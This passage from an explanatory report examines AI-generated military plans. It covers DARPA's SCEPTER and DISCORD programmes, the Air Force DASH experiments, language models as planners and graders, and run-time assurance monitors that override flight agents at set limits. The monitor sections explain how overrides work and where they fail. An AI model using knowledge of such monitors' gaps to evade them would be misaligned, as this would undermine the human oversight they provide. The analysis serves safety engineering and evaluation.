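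BAE Systems, the defence contractor, starts from simulators that the military has refined over decades. These are too slow for millions of trial runs, so its software learns a simplified copy from their output and searches that instead. Marco Pravia, the company's chief scientist on the project, told Breaking Defense that experts have to judge which details the copy can leave out. A mistake can produce a surprising plan that works only in the copy. If the copy leaves out fuel, for example, the search may favour a long flanking march that no real column could finish. Rerunning the plan in the full simulator should expose that error, but not a flaw that the two simulators share. A rerun also can't recover a good plan that the search missed because it depended on a missing detail, such as an attack in fog when the copy has no fog.

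Kofford said that military planners would judge whether the output was useful. That is a sensible test, though planners trained in doctrine may mark down exactly the plans that DARPA is looking for. Later experiments with human judges addressed the separate question of how machine plans measured up in quality.

The public record on SCEPTER mostly covers funding and speed. BAE Systems (2023) announced an $8.3 million contract for the first phase of a planned three-year programme. Charles River Analytics received $4 million for its first phase and $9.9 million for its second. Charles River claims that its system learned to play games lasting more than a day, cut training time a thousandfold and produced plans that people could understand. The company does not say in its announcement what it measured the thousandfold improvement against, and neither it nor DARPA's programme page gives scores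 comparing machine plans with human ones.

### Ender's Foundry and DISCORD

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), made the search for new tactics departmental policy. He ordered the armed forces to "put aside legacy approaches to combat" and to redesign their tactics and procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written (Department of War, 2026). Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He argues that rivals are adopting AI too and that the side that learns faster will win, but he cites no doctrine that has failed.

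Hegseth's order set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to discover and test new ways of fighting. Another, Ender's Foundry, is to improve AI-enabled simulation and feed the results back into the development of weapons and their use in operations.

DISCORD, DARPA's programme to build a tactics engine, implements Ender's Foundry. SCEPTER runs its search before a battle, whereas DISCORD's engine is meant to take in live sensor data and keep generating tactics as the battle changes. DARPA wants the engine to produce a portfolio of strategies instead of "a single optimized solution".

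The two-plan example shows why returning a single optimum can be dangerous. If engineers simulate a defender who has prepared for doctrine, the best plan is the unusual one, with a 0.7 chance of success. If the engine returns only this plan, the commander's chance falls to 0.2 once the real defender adapts. But diversity has no value in itself. A plan with a 0.55 chance of success against either preparation would beat the even mix, and the attacker could use it every day without hiding it. DARPA asks for strategies that are both "superior and genuinely diverse", which leaves room for such a plan.

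The work has three technical areas, according to an automated summary of DARPA's briefing slides in Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026):

- The Asymmetric Advantage Engine generates the strategies. It uses nonlinear time series techniques, which look for structure in measurements that change over time.
- Human-Machine Teaming is meant to help people and software work together and decide faster.
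- Live Adaptation Experimentation tests the combined system with real forces, people in simulators and forces that exist only in software.

IC News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* reproduces a list of methods that DARPA hopes to use. In model-predictive control, software plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with fresh data. Recurrence quantification analysis measures how often and how regularly a system returns to earlier states. It could plausibly help detect when an enemy stops behaving as before, but the solicitation doesn't specify a use for it. The solicitation requires results that commanders can understand and validate.

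The enemy can influence the engine through its live data. If a drone reports a column of decoys as real vehicles, the software will generate tactics as if the vehicles were there. DARPA wants commanders to be able to act in ways that adversaries cannot "poison", a computer science term for corrupting a system through its data, but it has not published how the engine would detect deception.

As of autumn 2026, DISCORD had a plan but no public results. Sweetspot describes two 12-month phases, during which DARPA will drop some teams, and a final exercise against enemy tactics that are new to the system. Teams from the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations that work for the government, will help with evaluation, according to Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026). DARPA's page gives 9 July as the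 deadline for proposals. GovDash's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* gives 29 July, still lists the notice as active and shows no contract value. Neither page names a winner. If work starts around the end of 2026, the final exercise will take place in late 2028.

### Measuring diversity and searching for it

DARPA's public material does not define "genuinely diverse", and Sweetspot notes that the criteria for judging proposals are in a restricted addendum. A definition matters because an engine could easily offer ten plans that differ only in which of two identical companies goes first.

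One way to measure diversity is to describe each plan with a few numbers, such as the share of the force on the northern route and the hour of the attack, and average the distance between pairs of plans. This takes little computation, but the result depends on which features someone chose.

Another measure compares the plans' success rates against different enemy preparations. In the two-plan example, these rates are (0.3, 0.8) for the doctrinal plan and (0.7, 0.2) for the unusual plan. A third plan might use a different road and still score (0.3, 0.8). It would look new on a map, but the defender could stop it with the same preparation that works against the doctrinal plan. This measure is closer to DARPA's stated purpose but requires much more computation. Testing 50 plans against 20 preparations, with 100 runs of each pairing, takes 100,000 simulated battles.

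Quality-diversity algorithms search for many good solutions that differ from one another. DARPA's list of methods for DISCORD does not include them, but they show how an engine could build a portfolio. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published one of the best known, MAP-Elites, in 2015. Applied to battle plans, it would work like this:

1. People choose the features that count as differences and divide each into ranges. Five ranges for the share of the force in the north and four for the hour of attack make a grid of 20 cells.
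2. The software generates some plans at random, simulates them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two plans belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher success rate.
3. It picks a stored plan at random, copies it and changes something small, such as moving one company to the southern route.
4. It simulates the altered plan and finds the right cell. If the cell is empty, or holds a plan with a lower success rate, the altered plan goes in. Otherwise the software discards it.
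5. It repeats the copying, altering and testing thousands of times, then returns the best plan it has found for each cell.

Suppose the software starts with a dawn attack that sends 80% of the force north and wins 62% of its simulated battles. An altered copy sends half the force north and wins only 41%. A search for the single best plan would usually discard the copy. MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell is empty, and later alterations might raise its win rate to 58%. Some of those alterations could also lead to strong plans in other cells that the software would never have reached by improving the original attack.

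The grid can fill with plans that scored well by luck. A plan that wins half its battles on average will win at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. Because each cell keeps its highest-scoring plan, a search that tests thousands of plans in ten battles each will collect many lucky ones. Engineers can correct for this by testing the surviving plans in many more battles before anyone sees them.

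Choosing the features lets people shape the options, which they can't do when they pick from a finished list. A staff could rule out every cell of the grid that involves entering a neutral country. It could also make distance from doctrine one of the features, so that the grid showed the best plan found at each distance. If the plans furthest from doctrine did only slightly better against a defender who expects doctrine, the staff would have little reason to accept the trouble they cause.

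A commander in a hurry cannot read 20 plans, so somebody has to cut the list to three or four. Taking the four with the highest success rates may lose the variety that the search produced, because they may all come from neighbouring cells. The engineers could instead take the best plan and add strong plans that differ from it, but they would have to decide how much quality to give up for variety.

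### The case for doctrine

A plan that surprises the enemy can also surprise nearby friendly units. For example, an air-defence crew may fire at a friendly aircraft that flies outside the agreed heights and routes.

Suppose that, in the two-plan example, confusion among friendly units lowers the unusual plan's chance of success by c, whatever the defender has prepared for. The even mix is still best, but its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − c/2. With c at 0.2, the unusual plan always fails against a defender who expects it, yet the mix still succeeds with probability 0.4, compared with the 0.3 that doctrine alone guarantees. The unusual plan stops helping only when c reaches 0.4, because even its best result is then no better than what doctrine guarantees. Much of the disagreement over doctrine is about the size of c. A simulator in which every unit understands its orders and carries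 them out perfectly sets c to zero, so it overstates unusual plans' chances of success. Exercises with real units could measure c, and DISCORD's last technical area provides an opportunity to do so.

Supplies are a harder limit. Software can move the planned main attack 200 kilometres south in seconds, but a fuel convoy averaging 40 kilometres an hour needs five hours to follow. A commander who wants to keep several plans open must either spread supplies among them, which weakens each one, or accept that only some of them can be carried out. An enemy who sees fuel and bridging equipment building up in the south can also guess where the attack will come, even if the commander chose the location at random.

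The German attack on France in May 1940 shows both the benefit and the danger of an unexpected plan. The best French and British divisions advanced into Belgium to meet the attack they expected, while most of the German tanks came through the Ardennes forest further south. The surprise was decisive, but the German columns sat in long traffic jams on a few forest roads, exposed to any serious air attack. The Allies failed to foresee where the main attack would come, but the German troops mostly fought as they had trained. This suggests a compromise in which planning engines search freely over where and when to attack, but units fight by familiar methods. The compromise would give up any advantage from new methods of fighting, which are much of what Hegseth asks for in his order.

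Commanders must also be able to explain a plan. Subordinates need to know its purpose so that they can adapt when it goes wrong, and superiors or investigators may later ask why the commander chose it. When a plan follows doctrine, everyone involved has already learned the reasons behind it. A plan found by search comes with a success rate, but neither that rate nor a clear description of what each unit will do explains why the plan should work. SCEPTER and DISCORD both call for plans that people can interpret, so DARPA recognises the problem.

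The designers reply that the commander still chooses. "This is not replacing humans," Kofford said of SCEPTER. Charles River Analytics says it aims to help planners examine more alternatives in the same time, and DARPA presents DISCORD's portfolio as a way to give commanders more freedom to use their own judgment.

Letting the commander choose among plans works well for coordination and supplies. A commander who knows that the fuel is in the north, or that the neighbouring brigade is inexperienced, can reject a plan that looked excellent in simulation. It works less well for staying unpredictable. If the commander always takes the plan with the highest score, an enemy with a similar simulator can calculate the same ranking. If the commander always takes the most familiar plan, the side is back at 0.3. Choosing at random avoids both problems but is awkward to defend. If an attack using the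 unusual plan failed, the commander might have to explain that both plans were equally good and a random draw decided between them. This reasoning justifies a policy of mixing plans, but it may not satisfy the families of those who died.

The reply also depends on the commander having time to choose. If DISCORD's tactics adapt continuously, each change must either wait for the commander's decision or go ahead under an earlier decision about a situation that no longer exists.

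## How people judge machine-generated plans

A commander choosing among an engine's plans first has to know which of them would work. Military staffs have always checked plans, but they wrote those plans themselves and remember why they included each part. They have to work out the reasons behind an engine's plan themselves, and the engine produces plans far faster than anyone can read them.

### What a staff checks

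Suppose an engine proposes that four fighters attack a radar site 900 kilometres away. Each aircraft can fly 2,600 kilometres on a full load of fuel. The route bends around air defences, so it is 1,100 kilometres each way, and the aircraft wait near the target for 20 minutes, which burns as much fuel as flying another 270 kilometres. With a reserve of 260 kilometres, each aircraft needs enough fuel for 2,730 kilometres, which is 130 more than it can fly. Adding a tanker fixes the plan, unless another plan is already using it.

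Software does this arithmetic faster and more reliably than people if it has the right data. Other checks need more judgement.

| Check | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Compare the plan with known fuel, range, timing, weapons and sensors | Notice what the data leaves out, such as a crew that has flown all night |
| Simulated outcome | Run the plan many times and count the successes | Decide whether the simulated enemy behaves like the real one |
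| Risk | Estimate the chance of each level of loss | Decide what losses the mission is worth |
| Legality | Look for protected sites and forbidden areas | Weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage |
| Commander's intent | Rank plans against a written statement of purpose | Spot a plan that fits the wording but defeats the purpose |

A simulated success rate looks more exact than it is. If a plan wins 70 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 78%, so the staff can't say with confidence that it is better than a plan that won 65. More runs narrow the interval, but they don't correct errors in how the simulator models the enemy.

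Averages can also hide a commander's choice about risk. Suppose one plan always loses one aircraft out of ten, and another has a 90% chance of losing none and a 10% chance of losing all ten. Both lose one aircraft on average. A commander with no replacements would probably take the first, but one who needs all ten aircraft for tomorrow's mission might gamble on the second.

Some legal checks are simple searches, such as checking whether a target is on a list of protected sites. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' military decisions, takes automation further. Three experts in military law turned broad legal principles into a checklist of specific items. A second language model, restricted to applying the checklist, then graded whether each model under test had identified the necessary constraints and stayed within the permitted actions. This makes it easy to grade thousands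 of answers in the same way. But the law of armed conflict forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which depends on the facts of each attack. A checklist can show that an answer considered whether the harm would be excessive, but not that it reached the right conclusion.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Suppose the written intent is to stop the enemy crossing a river this week. Blowing up the only bridge would achieve that, and software may well rank it first. But if the commander means to cross the same bridge next month and never wrote that down, a staff officer who knows this will reject the plan at once.

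### The first two DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-known public tests of machine-generated plans, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, software teams in Las Vegas build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each 2025 round covered one part of that scheme.

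DASH 1, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that battle managers worked through one combat scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about the same error rate. Since the unaided run came first, practice may account for some of the improvement. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by giving half the crews the tools in the first run.

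In DASH 2, which followed in July, six companies and one Air Force team built software to pick the best weapon system for an identified target. This can be slow because one attack may need weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. An airman told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without the tools. The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations and revised it as battle managers gave feedback.

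Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the software's error rates were similar to people's. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and he said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The fix came too late for the test, so the higher figure is a projection. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

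Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, sounded less satisfied. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target on a cloudy day. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

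Both accounts can be true. If people and software each get 30% of their plans wrong, a crew that writes three plans has about one bad plan to find, while a company's 6,000 solutions contain 1,800 bad ones. The Air Force has not published the human error rate in DASH 2, so "on par" does not show whether the people and the software did well or poorly.

Claims about speed also vary. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense also counted the number of plans and calculated a 400-fold difference, while Ohlund said it was 16-fold. All three figures describe how quickly the software makes recommendations and exclude the time a person needs to check them.

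### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, software and people had to produce whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling and timing. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

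Ohlund qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data and networks they normally use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the odds of each missile or jammer defeating a given target, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% system had also reworked every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

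DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can apply a new 20-page briefing more reliably than stressed people, but much weaker evidence of how such software would compare with experienced planners working on familiar problems with their own data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

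The Air Force has not published how many plans the 97% covers, who graded them, whether the graders knew which plans were machine-generated, or how the weaker systems scored. Any of these details could change what the result means.

If graders passed 32 of 33 plans, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from 85% to 99%, and if they passed 291 of 300, it would run from 94% to 98%. The second interval would still be too narrow if the 300 plans answered only a few problems, because plans for the same problem tend to share mistakes.

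Picking out the best tool also inflates the result. If seven tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time and graders check 20 plans from each, there is a 74% chance that at least one tool will score 95% or more by luck. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to retest the best-scoring tool on new problems.

The test may also have missed the sort of error that worried Claude. Because of limits in the simulation, staff announced weather effects manually, and Henley's examples of these effects are closed airfields and delays. If cloud never blocked an infrared sensor in the test, a tool that ignored cloud would not have scored lower.

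The Air Force has not published its definitions of "viable" and "tactically valid" either. In ordinary usage, a viable plan is one the available forces could carry out, and a tactically valid one makes military sense. A plan can be both and still lose to a competent enemy. The 97% score also does not show whether the best machine plan was better than the best human one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point but not perfect. Her remark is compatible with the score if graders passed plans that still needed work, though she may have been using a different company's tool.

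### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks of the first three rounds in an experiment called MASH. Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a Turkish news report, puts the number of personnel at about 100. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces. Each simulation used tools from three companies, connected by Air Force Research Laboratory software.

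Errors can build up in a chain like this. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, errs independently and never corrects an earlier tool's mistake, all three will be right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. Testing each tool separately therefore can't show how good the finished plans will be.

The published results are again mostly about speed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a battle manager says his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task before it had the tools, and completed five or six in the same time with them. The laboratory's experiment lead reported that the volume and quality of the plans rose in the second week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that his team was still analysing the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026), and the Air Force gave no viability rate.

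Another DASH round took place in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running, which tests whether a tool keeps proposing attacks that the new rules forbid. Ohlund said in the same article that the experiment focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make a valid-or-invalid score less useful because two experts may reasonably disagree about the same plan. The Air Force has published no accuracy figures from this round.

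### The reviewing load

Figures from DASH 2 allow a rough estimate of the work involved in checking. In a set of 6,000 options at 70% validity, 4,200 are valid and 1,800 are not. One person spending a minute on each would need 100 hours to check what the software produced in one hour, so a staff would need 100 people reading continuously to keep up. A minute is probably too short for a plan that involves several aircraft and a tanker.

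Nobody would read all 6,000 options. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options, and battle managers chose from the list. At least one of the top three would be valid 97% of the time if the ranking were unrelated to validity and errors were independent, but errors are seldom independent. If the software ignores cloud, every option that relies on an infrared weapon will fail on the same cloudy day, and the top three may all rely on one.

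Shared errors are also the easiest to remove automatically. One rule that compares each weapon's sensor with the weather would reject all the infrared plans at once. A single such fix could plausibly produce the improvement Ohlund described, from 70% to more than 90%. At 90%, 600 of 6,000 plans would still be bad, and a reviewer would still need 100 hours to check all 6,000 because they would not know in advance which ones were bad.

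When a computer ranks the plans, it does much of the judging. In *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that, with a human on the loop, the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Under the more usual definition, a person who must approve the plan is still in the loop, but that person reviews only the few plans near the top of the list. A staff can test the ranking by also reading a random sample from further down. If the sample contains plans as good as the top ones, the ranking isn't helping much, and the staff may be missing options it would have preferred.

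### Bad plans that pass review

Suppose that 30% of an engine's plans are invalid, and that reviewers catch 90% of those but also reject 5% of the good ones. Out of 6,000 plans, they accept 180 invalid ones and 3,990 good ones, so about 4.3% of the accepted plans are invalid. In general, if b is the share of plans that are invalid, c the share of those that reviewers catch and f the share of good plans that they reject, then the invalid share of accepted plans is

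b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If 4.3% of accepted plans are invalid and the errors are independent, a commander who carries out 20 accepted plans has about a 59% chance that at least one is invalid. The table shows how the result changes when the share of good plans that reviewers reject stays at 5%.

| Engine's plans that are invalid | Invalid plans that reviewers catch | Accepted plans that are invalid |
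|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 50% | 1.6% |

An engine whose plans were valid 97% of the time would pass on fewer bad plans with no review (3%) than a 70% engine would with careful review. This is a good argument for improving the software before adding reviewers, but it depends on the 97% rate holding up outside the test, and a staff that has stopped reviewing plans can't tell if the rate falls. A better engine may also make reviewers less careful through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The last row allows for this by cutting the catch rate to 50%.

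Nobody has published the share of faulty plans that reviewers caught in DASH. Organisers could measure it by planting plans with known faults among the machine's output and counting how many the reviewers found. They would need to include subtle faults, because a reviewer who notices a tank assigned to an air mission may still miss a problem with cloud cover.

The software's own explanations might raise or lower that rate. DefenseScoop reports that the DASH 2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings and that this made battle managers more confident. A reviewer is more likely to find the error if the explanation includes the assumptions, such as clear skies, than if it gives only the convincing-sounding reason that the target is hot and the weapon seeks heat.

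### Familiar plans and unfamiliar ones

Experts judge a plan partly by how closely it resembles plans they have seen work. This is quick and usually sensible, but it can go wrong in two ways.

A sound plan may look wrong because nobody has tried it. Fighter pilots would probably have rated the head-on gun attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials poorly, though it was sound under the contest's rules. Reviewers also need to know the equipment a plan uses. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone in his position would find it hard to judge a plan built around them.

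A flawed plan can also look right because it is familiar. An experienced reader fills in what a standard plan leaves out, assuming, for example, that someone has arranged the usual tanker when the engine may not have included one. The reader may also forget that the enemy knows the standard plan.

An overall error rate can conceal this bias. In the earlier calculation, reviewers wrongly reject 210 of the 4,200 good plans, or 5%. Suppose that 420 of the good plans are unfamiliar, and that reviewers reject 126 of those and 84 of the rest. They then reject 30% of the good unfamiliar plans and only about 2% of the good familiar ones. An air force that bought the engine to find new tactics would lose many of them at this stage and couldn't tell from the 5% average.

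Blind grading prevents graders from marking a plan down, or excusing its faults, because a machine wrote it. The organisers mix human and machine plans, rewrite them all in the same format so that the style doesn't reveal the source, and have at least two people grade each plan separately. The MASH experiment was set up for a different purpose. Henley describes battle managers acting as "expert evaluators" with the developers sitting directly behind them. That arrangement is excellent for fixing software quickly but poor for measuring how good it is, because the graders know whose work they are judging and have spent days helping to improve it.

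Blinding graders to a plan's source does not make a strange plan look less strange. Adversarial play helps more, because a skilled opponent receives the plan, or a good guess at it, and tries to beat it in a simulation. A familiar plan with a hidden weakness should do badly, since the opponent knows where to look, and an odd plan that keeps winning earns credit that graders might have denied it. The result depends on the opponent's skill, so a plan should face several opponents, each more than once.

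Independent simulators can catch plans that work only because of a modelling error. If each of two simulators wrongly passes 10% of bad plans, and their errors are unrelated, both will pass only 1% of them. But two teams may write separate software and still load the same faulty table of missile hit rates. DASH 3 had this weakness too, because people and software all planned from the same briefing. A plan that was valid according to the briefing could have failed if the briefing was wrong.

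### Language models as planners

Ekonomim reports that some of the tools in the DASH series use large language models alongside other kinds of machine learning. Researchers had been trying such models as planners since at least 2024, when Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT. They put excerpts of military doctrine and expert knowledge into the model's prompt and compared its plans in StarCraft II with those of a human expert and of software trained by reinforcement learning. Doctrine in the prompt probably makes plans easier for officers to read and accept. It may also make them more conventional, which expert graders would like even if the aim was to surprise an enemy.

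Later research has examined parts of planning that a score from simulated battles doesn't measure. For example, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found with MA-Bench that constraints can be omitted from the list used to check a plan. Such an omission can make every later check unreliable, because a plan may satisfy every listed constraint even though the one that matters is missing.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) deals with legal and moral risk. Its researchers ran crisis simulations in which one language model played every country, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in turn. Before each move, the model received profiles of the countries and a summary of recent events. The researchers scored the models' actions and left their written reasons for later study, which was sound because a model can write a careful justification for an unlawful attack. They chose these models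 because the companies behind them had Pentagon contracts, and they argue that harmful biases could survive retraining for military use. They accept that results from public models don't prove how private military versions would behave. The companies have also released newer models since the study.

For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces could use language models, and its answers included war games and decision support. The researchers were more cautious, noting the models' poor reasoning and citing earlier advice to use them only as aids to human operators. Their criticism of the models' reasoning will quickly become outdated as models improve, but commanders will still have to explain their plans.

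When there are thousands of plans to check, people may want a language model to grade them. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the practices of war-game umpires to this kind of automated grading, and cites earlier work including *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. A model that grades plans may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them, particularly if both learned from similar text. A panel of different models reduces this problem only as far as their errors differ. Researchers can compare the model's grades with those of experts on a sample of plans, but the experts need to grade blind and to have played out the unfamiliar plans, or the model will learn to match their preference for familiar ones.

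Language models can also invent facts, such as a missile that the unit does not have. Ohlund said his team saw no such "hallucinations" in DASH 3, but warned that models not trained on military jargon and acronyms remain at risk. Restricting a model to human-verified data, as DASH 3 did, is a well-established way to reduce the problem, according to Breaking Defense. Software can catch most of the remaining hallucinations by checking every unit, weapon and airfield in a plan against the official list. But if that list gives the wrong range for a real weapon, neither the software nor a reviewer who relies on the same list can catch the error.

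## Automatic limits on what an agent may do

Nobody has time to review an agent's manoeuvres during a dogfight, so engineers put a second, simpler program between the agent and the controls, a method called run-time assurance. The program overrides the agent only when the agent is about to cross a set limit, such as a minimum height.

### How the override works

The program repeats the same cycle many times a second:

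1. The agent proposes an action, such as a steeper dive.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft's motion to predict where that action would lead.
3. A switching rule checks whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the agent's action goes to the controls unchanged. If not, a backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers chose in advance, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.

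The rule has to look beyond the present moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can save it. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can go on obeying the limit. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is

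u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the action the agent proposes, u_b is the backup's action and u_act is what reaches the controls.

The safe set of a real aircraft is usually too complicated to write down, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can stay, such as a level circle. If the check fails, the aircraft can still fly the backup from its current state, which passed the same check earlier. As long as the model is accurate, the aircraft therefore always has a safe backup available.

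Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the agent may repeat the same action, and control can switch back and forth. Waiting longer avoids this but interrupts the mission more.

### Why engineers can verify the monitor

Nobody can test a learned policy's response to every situation. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this threshold through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

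The monitor is easier to verify because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. It shows that the switching rule keeps the aircraft in the safe set whatever command the agent proposes. Engineers can retrain or replace the agent without repeating the proof. They still have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and usually the backup controller, but these are short programs with limited functions.

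The proof applies to a model of the aircraft, so it fails if the real aircraft behaves differently enough or a sensor is wrong. The agent's quality still matters. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. An agent that creates such a situation every ten hours will crash about once in 10,000 hours, and one that does so every 1,000 hours will crash about once in a million hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn against treating run-time assurance as a substitute for confidence in the agent.

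### A worked limit on closing speed

Switching abruptly to a backup is a crude way to enforce a limit. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction that grows as the limit approaches. It is a number h(x), calculated from the aircraft's state x, that is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and the program allows only actions that satisfy

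ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small.

Take a minimum distance of 500 feet between two aircraft. If d is the gap and v the closing speed, both in feet, then h = d − 500 and ḣ = −v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 500)

With a gap of 2,000 feet and α = 0.5 per second, the closing speed may not exceed 0.5 × 1,500 = 750 feet per second, or about 444 knots. At 1,000 feet the maximum is 250 feet per second, and at 500 feet it is zero. If the agent's action would produce a closing speed of 900 feet per second at 2,000 feet, the usual form of the program replaces it with the closest permitted action, which here reduces the speed to 750 feet per second, rather than breaking off the attack.

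This simplified model leaves out several things that matter in a fight, including whether the aircraft can slow down fast enough. An aircraft that follows the limit exactly has to cut its closing speed at a rate of α²(d − 500), which at 2,000 feet is 375 feet per second every second, or nearly 12 g. That is more than an F-16 can manage, so an aircraft that is obeying the rule could become unable to keep obeying it a moment later. Setting α to 0.25 halves the permitted speed to 375 feet per second and cuts the required deceleration to about 3 g. A fuller model would also include turning away, which is how a pilot would normally avoid the collision.

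The closing speed also depends on the other aircraft. If it turns towards the agent's aircraft and adds 200 feet per second to the closing speed, an agent that was exactly at the limit is then well over it. Engineers can require the condition to hold for every movement the other aircraft might make within assumed bounds, but an enemy may exceed those bounds.

Delay and sensor error reduce the margin further. A delay of a fifth of a second at 750 feet per second uses up 150 feet, and a range sensor might read 100 feet too high. Subtracting both leaves a margin of 1,250 feet, which limits the closing speed to 625 feet per second.

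The best flight evidence for barrier functions comes from a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024 on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA's agents have flown. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, g-force and position. The researchers' program, Guardrails, blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

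command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive number that sets how early the program steps in. The weight is close to zero far from the limit and reaches 1 at the limit. Blending needs less computation than searching for the closest safe action, which helps on an aircraft with limited computing power.

Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its height limits and out of the forbidden airspace in every test, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum height, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the program began correcting earlier than it needed to. The researchers could have damped the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but they prioritized leaving the pilot some authority. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests because nobody had set a limit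 on the angles that caused it. The researchers left avoiding other aircraft for future work, so these flights didn't test anything like the 500-foot example.

### The F-16's ground collision system

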